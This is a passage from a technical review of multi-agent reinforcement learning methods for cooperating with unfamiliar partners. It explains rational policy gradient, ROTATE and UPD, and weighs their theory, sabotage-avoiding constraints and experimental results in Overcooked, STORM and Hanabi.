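The guarantee covers only rational partners, since the victim still loses a point against a partner who plays E. It also concerns worst-case rather than average performance. If 80% of future partners play C, a victim that always plays A averages 0.8, while the robust victim averages 0.5. In a longer game, an agent can watch its partner and adapt, so it may not have to give up as much average reward.

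Lauffer and colleagues also tried a game in which the players prefer different conventions. If the victim plays A and the adversary plays C, the victim gets 3 and the adversary gets 2. B with D gives them 2 and 3, A with D gives both 0, and B with C gives both 1. With the constraint, the adversary ended up playing C and D equally often. The victim then averages 1.5 whichever move it plays, although either convention would give it at least 2.

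In a zero-sum game, the constraint does not rule out the most damaging adversary. That adversary is already a best response to the victim, so the victim can serve as π′. A perfect attack on KataGo, for example, would satisfy the constraint.

### Sabotage that the constraint allows

E is easy to exclude because it is bad with every victim. In longer games, the constraint as written still allows two kinds of sabotage.

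Some sabotage still counts as rational because it is a best response to a partner with whom no policy can score. In STORM, the coin-matching game, the unrestricted adversary collected no coins. If its partner also collects none, every policy scores 0, so every policy, including collecting nothing, is a best response. The same happens in the Overcooked kitchen that separates the cooks if one of them stands still all game.

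The other kind is the handshake. A best response has to earn the highest possible score with its partner, but it can do anything in situations the two never reach. The cook who sabotages anyone who leaves its plate untouched never sabotages a partner who always picks the plate up, so its policy can be a best response to that partner. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to requiring only that an adversary be competent with its best partner.

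A stricter rule could exclude both by requiring a best response to a partner who makes every possible move at least occasionally. Such a partner would sometimes pick up a coin, which would make collecting coins worthwhile. It would also sometimes leave the plate by accident, and the cook would then do better to keep cooking.

Lauffer and colleagues' definition does not include this condition. Their training method is stricter than the definition in practice, because it never rewards an adversary for scoring badly.

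### Teaching the adversary indirectly

To check the constraint directly, a program would have to search for a suitable partner for every policy the adversary might adopt. *Rational policy gradient* (RPG) avoids this search by giving each adversary a training partner, called a *manipulator*. The adversary itself is called a *base agent*, and the two have different goals:

- base agent: maximise U(base agent, manipulator)
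- manipulator: maximise O, the original adversarial goal

The base agent is trained to score well with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator is trained to make the base agent do badly with the victim, but it does not play in the games with the victim and can influence them only by changing what the base agent learns. Agents without an adversarial goal, such as a victim in training, do not need a manipulator.

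Take a victim that always plays A. The manipulator sits in the victim's seat in the copy of the game and plays A with probability m. No manipulator can teach the base agent to play E, because E loses a point with every partner. Suppose the base agent has already dropped E and plays C with probability c. Its score with the manipulator is

m × c + (1 − m) × (1 − c)

Increasing c changes this by 2m − 1 times the increase. If the base agent takes a learning step of size α, its new probability of playing C is

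c′ = c + α(2m − 1)

Before this step, the victim scores c against the base agent, whatever the manipulator does. After the step, it scores c′, which depends on m. The manipulator lowers this score by playing A less often. If the manipulator always plays B, each step of size 0.1 lowers c by 0.1, until the base agent always plays D and the victim scores 0. The base agent has learned to cooperate with a partner who plays B, which happens to make it a bad partner for the victim.

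This is a form of *opponent shaping*. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other players as a fixed part of the environment, whereas opponent shaping assumes that they are learning too and tries to influence what they learn. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) divides the effect of a change in the shaper's policy into a direct effect on the shaper's own score and an indirect effect through the other player's learning. The manipulator has only the indirect effect, because it does not play in the games that its goal refers to.

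*ConventionPlay* points out that LOLA, an early shaping method, needs to know in advance how the other player learns. That would be a problem when playing with strangers, but in RPG the same designer trains both agents and so knows their learning rule.

Each round of RPG has five steps:

1. Copy the base agents.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and take one or more learning steps to raise its score.
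3. Let the updated copies play the games that the adversarial goal refers to, such as games with the victim.
4. Work out how a small change in each manipulator would have changed those results through the learning in step 2, and adjust the manipulator accordingly.
5. Return to the real base agents and let each take one learning step with its manipulator.

When training ends, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the base agents.

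### Looking further ahead

The number of learning steps in step 2 is the *lookahead*. With a short lookahead, training can cycle. The base agent learns to play D against a victim that prefers A, the victim switches to B, the base agent switches to C, and so on. With a longer lookahead, the manipulator can account for the victim's response. Lauffer and colleagues found that a longer lookahead made the victim settle on the even mix in the game with C, D and E. In rock-paper-scissors, the players stopped cycling when the lookahead was longer than about eight steps.

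A long lookahead takes a lot of computation. Letting the copies take larger steps than the real base agents is an alternative that takes less. In STORM, the copies' learning rate was four times that of the base agents.

Step 4 also requires calculating how the base agent's learning step would change if the manipulator played differently. In a large game, agents use sample games to estimate how to change their policies. The standard method makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them, which is enough for the base agent but not for the manipulator. A different manipulator would have led to different sample games, and the standard formula ignores this because it treats the games as fixed.

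RPG uses an existing estimator called Loaded DiCE to account for this. It multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1, so the rewards don't change. But the factor's derivative reflects how the players' policies affected the chance of the actions that led to the reward. A program can then differentiate the formula twice, once for the base agent's learning step and once for the manipulator's effect on that step. The estimates are noisy, so each update needs many sample games.

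### Practice with the real partner

A base agent that practised only with its manipulator would find the victim unfamiliar. The manipulator could exploit this by training the base agent in such odd situations that it could not play properly with anyone else. RPG therefore includes some games in which the base agent tries to score well with the partners it will later face. Lauffer and colleagues call this *partner-play regularization*. The base agent's objective is

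(1 − ε) × score with the manipulator + ε × score with the real partner

with ε set to 0.15 in STORM and 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi. This is compatible with the idea of rationality, since the base agent is in effect learning a best response to a partner who usually plays like the manipulator and occasionally like the victim. It also makes a successful attack more convincing, because the adversary has made some effort to cooperate with the victim.

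The right weight depends on the purpose. When training varied teams, Lauffer and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.1 gave more distinct strategies, while values between 0.1 and 0.2 gave more robust agents. Much higher values left the manipulator with no influence.

### Five methods

RPG can replace the adversary in existing methods while leaving their goals the same. Lauffer and colleagues built five versions:

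| Use | Method | Manipulator's goal | Other agents that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws | AP-RPG | Lower the victim's score | None |
| Repair flaws | AT-RPG | Lower the victim's score | Victim |
| Find flaws by regret | PAIRED-A-RPG | Raise the victim's regret | Antagonist |
| Repair flaws by regret | PAIRED-RPG | Raise the victim's regret | Victim, antagonist |
| Train varied teams | AD-RPG | Raise self-play scores and lower cross-play scores | None |

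PAIRED was originally a method for designing training environments, such as mazes. It has three agents. The *adversary* builds the environment, and the *protagonist* and the *antagonist* each try to do well in it. The adversary's reward is

antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, and the protagonist can learn from such a maze. When researchers use PAIRED to train teammates, the adversary is a teammate instead of a maze designer, and the protagonist is the victim.

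The antagonist's score approximates the best score anyone could reach with that teammate, so the difference between it and the victim's score estimates the victim's cooperative regret. The antagonist does not need to be an exact best response at every stage. Wang and colleagues note in *ROTATE* that regret can be defined with a learned partner, as long as that partner and the teammate are both trained to increase it.

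Unlike a maze, a teammate can cooperate with the antagonist and sabotage the protagonist. PAIRED-RPG therefore gives the regret-based reward to a manipulator, while the adversary learns only to score well with its manipulator and, to a small extent, with its real partners. In the game where the players prefer different conventions, PAIRED-RPG settled on one convention, so the victim earned at least 2 instead of the 1.5 it averaged with AT-RPG.

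AD-RPG trains several teams at once, each with its own manipulator. The manipulators optimize the usual diversity objective, with λ set to 0.25 and the average cross-play score in place of the highest. In the one-move game where ordinary diversity training rewarded a switch from C to D, AD-RPG kept C, because no partner makes D the better choice.

### Are the teams really different?

Lauffer and colleagues compared three ways of training two teams in Overcooked's cramped kitchen:

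| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Ordinary adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

By the usual measure, CoMeDi and ordinary adversarial diversity produced very different teams, while AD-RPG produced no such teams. But when agents from the first two methods played with the other team, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a soup. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real variety. *OvercookedV2* used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about most of the original kitchens.

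The result for CoMeDi is surprising because mixed play should discourage this kind of blocking, as it did in Balance Beam. The effect of mixed play depends on its weight relative to cross-play, so a different weight might have given a different result.

AD-RPG's two teams had played together before the cross-play test, because partner-play gives each team some practice at scoring well with the other. Their score of 240 is therefore not strictly a cross-play score. It shows that the teams did not sabotage each other, but not that they would do equally well with an unfamiliar partner.

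STORM gives better evidence of variety because it has two obvious conventions, red and green. After about 10,000 episodes of training with AD-RPG, the two teams began to collect different colours and their cross-play score fell. It never reached zero, whereas CoMeDi's did in the same game. When agents from different AD-RPG teams played together, each first picked up a coin of its own team's colour. They then responded to the mismatch by collecting a coin of the other colour, which gave them some chance of a match.

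To make sabotage easy to recognise, Lauffer and colleagues then changed the game so that both agents lost 0.1 points for every timestep that either spent in the top-left corner. Standing there has no purpose except to lower the score. CoMeDi's agents learned to get large negative scores in cross-play, while AD-RPG's agents avoided the corner with every partner. This is the clearest evidence that AD-RPG can find a different convention without rewarding sabotage.

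### Playing with agents from other runs

A harder test pairs agents from separate training runs. For each of several games, Lauffer and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play, ten by ordinary adversarial diversity and ten by AD-RPG. Five of the self-play agents received a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, and the other five received a larger one. The researchers then paired the 30 agents in every combination and averaged the results of 1,000 games per pair.

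In the cramped kitchen and the one that separates the cooks, self-play agents often scored well with partners trained the same way but close to zero with agents from other methods. In the separated kitchen, where one cook has to pick up the onions that the other passes, even the two groups of self-play agents could not work together. AD-RPG's agents did almost perfectly in the receiving role with every kind of partner, whereas the other agents could handle only one way of passing. Passing was harder because success then depended on whether the partner could adapt.

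Two larger kitchens, where cooks can move around a ring or a central counter, allow more solutions. In these kitchens, self-play agents from different runs scored very little together, even with the larger bonus. AD-RPG's agents scored much higher with each other and rarely scored near zero.

The results for Hanabi were less clear. The researchers used small versions with three or four colours and ranks, and the agents had no memory of earlier moves. Self-play agents with the larger bonus did much better with each other than those with the smaller one, probably because they all found similar strategies. On their project page, Lauffer and colleagues describe AD-RPG's performance as comparable to or stronger than that of the other methods. Agents without memory are less likely to develop the elaborate codes that make full Hanabi difficult, so these experiments are a weak test of whether AD-RPG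 can cope with such codes.

The tests in Overcooked are good evidence that AD-RPG's agents can work with unfamiliar partners, but they do not show that the manipulators are the reason. AD-RPG's agents also practised with a second agent that was learning its own strategy, which self-play agents never did. A useful comparison would be two agents that practise with each other to the same extent but without manipulators. The grids also leave out CoMeDi and other methods that train an ego agent on a set of partners. Those methods are more natural baselines because they are also meant to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners.

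### A cook who walks the other way

AP-RPG looks for flaws in a finished policy. Lauffer and colleagues used it to attack a cook trained by self-play, which scored 240 with its own partner in the cramped kitchen. The attack reduced the score to 4.6 without blocking the plate dispenser. The victim had learned to move clockwise around its partner and relied on its partner doing the same, but the adversary moved counterclockwise. When the two cooks met, each waited for the other to get out of the way, and neither made progress.

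This reveals a flaw in the victim that the blocked dispenser did not. Moving counterclockwise is a perfectly good way to make soup, and a cook who could move in either direction could work with the adversary. A person joining the kitchen might easily walk counterclockwise too.

It also complicates the claim that the cramped kitchen allows very little variety. Cooks can move clockwise or counterclockwise, and the self-play cook can handle only one of these conventions. AD-RPG's teams may have learned to handle both, or they may have learned to move in the same direction. Either would explain their score of 240 together.

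The attack does not work reliably. In an August 2025 preprint, Lauffer and colleagues report that it succeeded in two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1, a detail that the published version leaves out. A developer who ran the attack once and found nothing would have learned little about whether the cook was robust.

### Attacks in STORM

The most informative test of the attacks used the seven STORM victims that cannot see their partner's position. The researchers attacked each one with AP-RPG and PAIRED-A-RPG. A score of 1 is the best possible:

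| Victim's training | Score at end of training | Score under AP-RPG | Score under PAIRED-A-RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two attacks give opposite results for the self-play victim. Under AP-RPG, it and AD-RPG's victim are the most robust of the seven, but PAIRED-A-RPG reduces the self-play victim's score to 0.16.

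PAIRED-A-RPG's result must be closer to the truth here. Both attacks are supposed to produce rational adversaries, and AP-RPG looks for the one that lowers the victim's score most. If it had found that adversary, its result could not have been higher than PAIRED-A-RPG's. Its score of 0.96 therefore means that it missed a flaw that PAIRED-A-RPG found. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that AP-RPG finds weaknesses inconsistently. PAIRED-A-RPG may do better because its manipulator also gains when the adversary works better with the antagonist, which gives it something to learn from even before the victim's score moves.

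The scores under attack are therefore upper limits on how well each victim does against its worst rational partner, just as the attacks on KataGo gave only a lower limit on its exploitability. For example, the adversary that AT-RPG's victim trained with lowered the victim's score to 0.65, but the new attacks lowered it only to 0.72 and 0.88.

The rules of STORM give another reason for caution. Suppose a victim can learn nothing about which coins its partner has collected, and a fraction r of its own coins are red. Its chance of a match is r with a partner who collects only red coins and 1 − r with one who collects only green, so it must average 0.5 or less with at least one of them. Yet the victims from PAIRED-RPG and AT-RPG scored between 0.72 and 0.88 under attack. They may have picked up clues about their partners, for example from which coins had disappeared. Otherwise, the attacks failed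 to find the worst partner.

Even so, PAIRED-RPG and AT-RPG clearly produced more robust victims than self-play did, at least against the attacks that Lauffer and colleagues tried. AD-RPG's victim was hardly more robust, scoring 0.25 under PAIRED-A-RPG compared with 0.16 for the self-play victim. This is understandable, because AD-RPG rewards each team for a high self-play score, and a team that cannot see what its partner is doing gets the highest score by always collecting the same colour. In the original STORM, the agents could notice a mismatch and adapt, but here they had much less information for doing so.

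This matters because Lauffer and colleagues recommend AD-RPG for training robust agents, and it is the only one of their training methods they tested in Overcooked and Hanabi. PAIRED-RPG and AT-RPG did better under attack but have been tried only in STORM and small matrix games. So far, none of the three has proved robust in both kinds of test.

### Costs and open problems

RPG takes more time than the methods it replaces. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, ordinary adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trained two agents. AD-RPG took about three times as long as adversarial diversity, or roughly six times as long as self-play. The extra time grows in proportion to the number of learning agents but does not otherwise increase with the size of the game. Every run finished within 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

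The method is also sensitive to its training settings. Manipulators often have to learn much faster than base agents, and in STORM their learning rate was 80 times as high. In the preprint, Lauffer and colleagues mention that poorly chosen settings could make a manipulator's policy collapse, so that it earned very little reward. If the base agent scores 0 with a manipulator whatever policy it uses, the manipulator no longer influences what the base agent learns.

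They also avoided PPO, a popular learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update, because the limit might interfere with the manipulator's calculation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes a shaping method that works with PPO, but it would need adapting because a manipulator's goal concerns games it does not play in. Lauffer and colleagues suggest looking into methods that avoid the compute-heavy second derivative. One of these, M-FOS, has to play with the same partner repeatedly and reset its learning each time, according to *ConventionPlay*. This is easy to do in a simulation, though impractical with people.

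A more basic problem is that RPG doesn't guarantee that the base agents end up rational. Each base agent is trying to learn a best response to a manipulator that keeps changing, and it may never reach one. The preprint calls RPG "only an approximate solution" for this reason. A developer could test a base agent by freezing its manipulator and training a new agent with that manipulator. If the new agent scored much higher than the base agent, the base agent would not be a best response to that manipulator, though it might still be a best response to some other policy.

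The evidence for RPG comes mainly from its developers. Later work on unfamiliar partners has focused on other methods. *ConventionPlay* compares its agents with CoMeDi's and does not discuss RPG in its review of earlier work. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library with a benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, evaluates algorithms including CoMeDi, L-BRDiv and ROTATE.

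## Requiring the adversary to be competent

Wang and colleagues, who developed ROTATE, want teammates that the ego agent works badly with but that some other partner could work well with, starting from every situation the ego agent reaches with them. They call a teammate *competent* if the best response to it can score at least a set threshold K, so a teammate can be useful without being anyone's ideal partner. They assume that an agent's future teammates will be competent and act in good faith, so practice with saboteurs would prepare it for partners it is unlikely to meet.

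### Worst-case regret

Suppose a designer knew which teammates the ego agent would meet. Raising its average score with them would be the same as lowering its average regret, because the best possible score with each teammate does not depend on the ego agent. Since nobody knows the future teammates, Wang and colleagues minimise the worst regret instead:

min over ego of [max over competent τ of regret(ego, τ)]

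An ego agent with a worst regret of zero would play as well with every competent teammate as that teammate's best response. In some games no such agent exists. Suppose two agents must each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and score 1 only if they pick different ones. Some teammates always take the first object and others always take the second. An ego agent that takes the first object with probability p has a regret of p with the first kind of teammate and 1 − p with the second, so its worst regret is at least 0.5.

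Maximizing regret does not by itself produce competent teammates. In this game both players receive the number in the cell:

| | Teammate: X | Teammate: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent: A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Ego agent: B** | 5 | 0 |

If the ego agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 with X and 1 − p with Y. A search for high regret picks Y, although no agent can score more than 1 with Y. Requiring a score of at least 2 would exclude Y, but the ego agent can only learn to prefer A by playing with Y, since A and B score the same with X.

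### Competence from the start of play

To keep teammates competent, the designer can add a reward for the score that the teammate reaches with its best partner. Let S be that score and E the ego agent's score with the same teammate. The teammate then maximizes

regret + λ × S = (1 + λ) × S − E

Let R_max be the highest score that any team can reach, and R_min the lowest score that any teammate can inflict on the ego agent. A teammate from the best possible team would earn at least λ × R_max, because regret is never negative. The teammate that maximizes the objective must earn at least as much, so

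(1 + λ) × S − E ≥ λ × R_max

E cannot be lower than R_min, which gives Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1:

S ≥ (λ × R_max + R_min) / (1 + λ)

The teammate is therefore sure to reach the threshold K if λ is at least (K − R_min) / (R_max − K). For example, if scores run from −1 to 1 and the designer requires 0.5, λ must be at least 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. If the designer requires 0.9, λ must be at least 19, and regret would then have very little influence on the teammate's training.

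### Where the best partner never goes

Theorem 1 covers only the score a teammate can reach with its best partner from the start of a game. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best partner keeps its distance, so the pair scores well and the robot counts as competent when measured from the start of the game. But once the robot has stopped in the corridor, no partner can finish a dish.

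The robot might have learned this from an objective that put safety first. It might also have learned it from the objective above, because stopping only when the ego agent comes close raises regret without lowering S. For this reason, Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can gain by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the ego agent.

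A low score with the ego agent is not sabotage under this definition if another partner could still do well from the same situation. Wang and colleagues consider such a score desirable because it shows that the teammate follows a convention the ego agent doesn't know. In contrast, a teammate that deliberately plays unplayable cards in Hanabi is incompetent, because this reduces what any partner could score from then on.

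ROTATE removes the incentive by measuring regret and competence in situations from the middle of the game. Some come from games between the teammate and the ego agent, and the rest from games between the teammate and a partner trained to be its best response. For a situation s, let S(s) be the score that the best partner could still reach and E(s) the score that the ego agent would reach. The teammate maximizes the sum of two averages:

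- over situations from games with the ego agent: (1 + λ₁) × S(s) − E(s)
- over situations from games with the trained partner: (1 + λ₂) × S(s) − E(s)

The effect is easiest to see with one round left to play. Two players choose H or T and score 1 if they match and 0 if they differ, but either can also sabotage the round, which costs both a point. Suppose the ego agent is about to play H, in a situation that the trained partner never reaches. If the objective counts competence only from the start, S doesn't depend on what the teammate does here, so the teammate gains only by lowering E:

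| Teammate plays | S(s) | E(s) | Reward if only the start counts | ROTATE's reward with λ₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sabotage | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first objective favours sabotage, while ROTATE's favours T, which follows the other convention. If the weight λ₁ were 0, sabotage and full cooperation would both earn 0, because the ego agent does as well as anyone could in either case.

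Using both kinds of situation also discourages handshakes. The trained partner sometimes takes over after the ego agent has missed the signal, and the ego agent sometimes takes over after the partner has given it, so the teammate can no longer tell from the signal which of the two it is playing with.

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to these situations. If Λ is λ₁ + λ₂, then

average of S(s) ≥ (Λ × R_max + 2 × R_min) / (Λ + 2)

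R_max and R_min are now averages over the situations that arise in training. If they are again 1 and −1, Λ must be at least 6 to guarantee an average of 0.5, for example 3 for each weight.

This guarantee is weaker than competence in every situation. With both weights at 3, half of the average comes from games with the ego agent. A teammate with an S(s) of 1 throughout its games with the trained partner could average 0 in its games with the ego agent and still satisfy the theorem. Theorem 2 also drops the guarantee for the start of the game, where researchers usually define competence. Both theorems assume that training finds the teammate with the highest possible reward.

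### The training loop

ROTATE alternates between making a new teammate and improving the ego agent:

1. **Start a new pair.** Freeze the ego agent, and create a teammate and a partner with random weights.
2. **Play four kinds of game.** The teammate plays with its partner and with the ego agent from the start. It also plays with its partner from situations recorded in the ego agent's games, and with the ego agent from situations recorded in the partner's games.
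3. **Train the pair.** The partner learns to score well with the teammate, while the teammate learns to maximize the objective above. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. **Store the teammate.** Add it to a buffer that holds all earlier teammates.
5. **Train the ego agent.** Let it practise with teammates drawn at random from the buffer, then return to step 1.

If a game cannot restart from a recorded situation, the program can let one partner play until a random moment and then switch to the other. The ego agent can use its memory of the game so far to work out what kind of teammate it has, while the teammates respond only to the current situation.

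Every teammate in the buffer has the same chance of being the next practice partner. Concentrating on the worst cases could leave the ego agent spending all its time on teammates with whom it cannot improve, because some regret is impossible to remove, as in the game with two objects. The pressure to improve comes from the new teammates, since each one targets the current ego agent.

The method depends on the trained partner being close to a true best response. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving new partners twice as much practice with five stored teammates in each of two tasks. In the Overcooked kitchen with a central counter, the new partners scored only 0.9 points higher than the originals on average, but one scored 23 points higher and another 29 points lower. The regret of new teammates in that kitchen typically peaked at 25 to 50 points, so these errors are large enough to affect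 which teammates seem useful.

### The sabotage game

The first test repeats the H and T game for up to five rounds. Sabotage by either player ends the game. Four combinations of moves let it continue, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 possible histories after which the players must move.

Wang and colleagues trained teammates with ROTATE and with plain regret from the start of the game, and checked the last teammate's choice after each history. The teammate trained with plain regret was almost certain to sabotage after over a third of the histories, while the probability of sabotage with ROTATE was near zero after every history.

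Rewarding competence from the start helped only partly. Even with λ = 5, the average probability of sabotage was 0.21. ROTATE's objective brought it to zero with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0, but only to 0.08 with λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 5. This fits the reasoning above, because λ₁ applies to the situations the ego agent reaches.

### Six tasks

Wang and colleagues then tested ROTATE in the five original Overcooked kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, where two players move around a seven-by-seven grid and must work together to collect each of three apples. They compared it with six other methods:

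- PAIRED, the regret method with three learners.
- Minimax Return, which uses ROTATE's loop but trains each teammate to lower the ego agent's score.
- BRDiv and CoMeDi, which look for incompatible teams.
- Fictitious co-play, which trains the ego agent with self-play agents saved at different stages of their training.
- COLE, which trains each new agent mainly with the existing agents that are hardest to work with.

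Each task had 9 to 13 test teammates, which were a mix of self-play agents, BRDiv agents and hand-written programs. The table shows average scores with these teammates for ROTATE and the three most informative competing methods. It omits the other methods, none of which came first or second in any task.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of apples) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
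| Cramped kitchen | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Central counter | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Separated cooks | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |

ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but its lead was clear in only some of them. Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a random ROTATE run would outscore a random run of another method with a random test teammate. They could not rule out a 50% chance of this against CoMeDi in the ring and the separated kitchen, or against PAIRED in the kitchen with a central counter.

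The number of training teammates may explain part of ROTATE's lead. CoMeDi had 10 teammates because training more would have taken too long, and BRDiv had three or four because larger sets tended to include teams that never learned to score. ROTATE produced 30 in the foraging task. Producing more teammates from the same total amount of play is an advantage of ROTATE, but it does not show whether those teammates are better to practise with.

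ROTATE was also the most reliable method with difficult teammates. With its worst test teammate in each task, it reached between 34% and 79% of the best possible score. It beat every other method on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where it came second.

In that kitchen, each cook has a separate half with everything needed to make soup, and they share only the pots on the counter between them. A good team divides the work, with one cook filling the pots and the other delivering the soup, but either cook can also earn a lot alone. The adversary in Minimax Return could not reduce the ego agent's score to zero, and the ego agent learned to do the whole job alone. It did well with most test teammates, though less well with the cooperative ones from self-play. In the foraging task, where no agent can collect an apple alone, the same method came last.

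ROTATE seems to have stopped producing useful teammates in Asymmetric Advantages. After the eighth round, the estimated regret of each new teammate stayed below zero. True regret cannot be negative, so the trained partners must have played worse with the new teammates than the ego agent did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the ego agent's strength and partly to too little training in each round.

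They also tested the agents with programs that imitate people, trained on the games that Carroll and colleagues recorded. The scores below are fractions of what two copies of the imitator earned together:

| Kitchen | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Ring | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Central counter | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
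| Separated cooks | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

ROTATE was the most consistent method, and no other did significantly better in any kitchen. But every figure is below 1, so the imitator did better with a copy of itself than with any of these agents. Imitators copy people's mistakes and can get stuck in ways that people do not, so they are an imperfect substitute for human partners.

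### Which parts of ROTATE matter

Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time. Measuring plain regret from the start of the game gave worse ego agents in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding a reward for competence from the start closed some of the gap in four of the six tasks. They conclude that this simpler constraint is enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks, though they expect the full objective to do better across a wider range of tasks. The sabotage game therefore provides stronger evidence than Overcooked for checking competence throughout the game.

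Removing the buffer lowered scores in all tasks except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because the ego agent forgot earlier conventions. The finished set of stored teammates was also useful for training a new ego agent, which did about as well as the original in three tasks and worse in the other three.

Raising the competence weights made the training teammates easier to work with but did not always produce a better ego agent. Intermediate weights worked best in the separated kitchen, the kitchen with a central counter, and Asymmetric Advantages. Higher weights were better in the other three tasks. A designer therefore has to tune the weights for each task.

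The stored teammates mostly behaved as intended. In the kitchen with a central counter, Wang and colleagues found seven conventions, including passing onions across the counter and working alone along a fixed route. They saw no cook block the way or hoard supplies. In the foraging task, though, two of the 30 teammates stood idle and scored zero with everyone. The theorems do not rule this out, because training can fail to find the best teammate.

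To look for handshakes, they replaced a growing share of each trained partner's moves with random ones. A teammate that relied on a handshake should suddenly stop cooperating when its partner gets the signal wrong. In the same kitchen, the average score instead fell gradually, from 141 with no random moves to 128 with 30% and 102 with half. This is reassuring, but an average over many teammates could hide a sudden drop in a few of them.

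### Competent or rational?

The constraints used by Lauffer and colleagues and by ROTATE exclude different teammates. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, which still allows it to collect no coins in STORM or to sabotage any partner that fails its handshake. ROTATE requires the adversary to be competent throughout the game, which excludes both behaviours, because even the best partner could not score once the sabotage had begun.

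However, a teammate can be competent without being the best partner for anyone. In the game where E always earns both players 1, Lauffer and colleagues' constraint excludes a beginner who has not noticed E and plays D, although D scores 0.9 with B. Suppose the ego agent plays A, which scores 0 with D, and both of ROTATE's weights equal λ. The teammate then earns 0.9 × (1 + λ) in each average by playing D and λ by playing E. ROTATE therefore trains the ego agent with the beginner rather than with a teammate who plays E whenever λ is below 9.

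This flexibility also allows some behaviour that Lauffer and colleagues count as self-sabotage. In their one-move game without handshakes, C scores 1 with A and 0 with B, while D scores 0.9 with A and −1 with B. Against an ego agent that plays B, ROTATE would choose D over C for any λ below 9, because D lowers the ego agent's score more and still works well with A. The ego agent's best reply to either teammate is A, so it would learn the same thing from both.

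The rationality constraint needs no threshold or weight, and it also applies when players' interests partly conflict, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that all players share one score. They did not compare ROTATE with rational policy gradient, so their results do not show which constraint produces better ego agents.

They also have no theory of why keeping teammates competent in games with the ego agent should help that agent learn, since their proofs only concern the teammates. Another limitation is that training a new teammate and partner from scratch every round takes a lot of computation.

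The main version of ROTATE also needs players who can see the whole situation, because a new partner must be able to take over mid-game. For a foraging task in which players see only nearby squares, Wang and colleagues added a network that estimates what is out of sight. ROTATE scored 0.89 with this network and 0.75 without it, while CoMeDi scored 0.70.

### Choosing partners by how much scores vary

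Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid the cost of training teammates. Their method, UPD, makes each practice partner by adding random moves to the ego agent's own policy:

partner = ε × random policy + (1 − ε) × ego policy

UPD picks ε at random between 0 and 1, so partners range from a copy of the ego agent to one that moves entirely at random. Some also have a lasting preference for certain moves, such as going left. The ego agent plays 10 games with each new partner, and UPD keeps the partners with whom the ego agent's scores vary most.

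Suppose the ego agent scores 100 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The variance of its score is 10,000 × q × (1 − q), which is 2,500 when q is 0.5, 900 when q is 0.1, and 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds. UPD therefore ignores partners who make success either impossible or certain.

Variance takes less compute to estimate than regret and can stand in for it, but it can miss teammates that ROTATE looks for. If a teammate always follows a convention the ego agent does not know, the score is 0 every time, so the variance is 0 even though the regret is as high as it can be. Variance can also come from the partner's random moves, which the ego agent may be unable to do anything about. In any case, UPD is unlikely to produce a very different convention, because its partners are noisy copies of the ego agent. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that these partners differ mainly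 in skill and in simple preferences for certain moves.

Even so, the method worked well in Overcooked. These are average scores over the five kitchens with unfamiliar partners:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Varied population of 48 partners (MEP) | 67.8 |
| Partners with a fixed share of random moves (E3T) | 76.8 |
| UPD without preferences for certain moves | 85.6 |
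| UPD without selection by variance | 90.0 |
| UPD | 94.4 |

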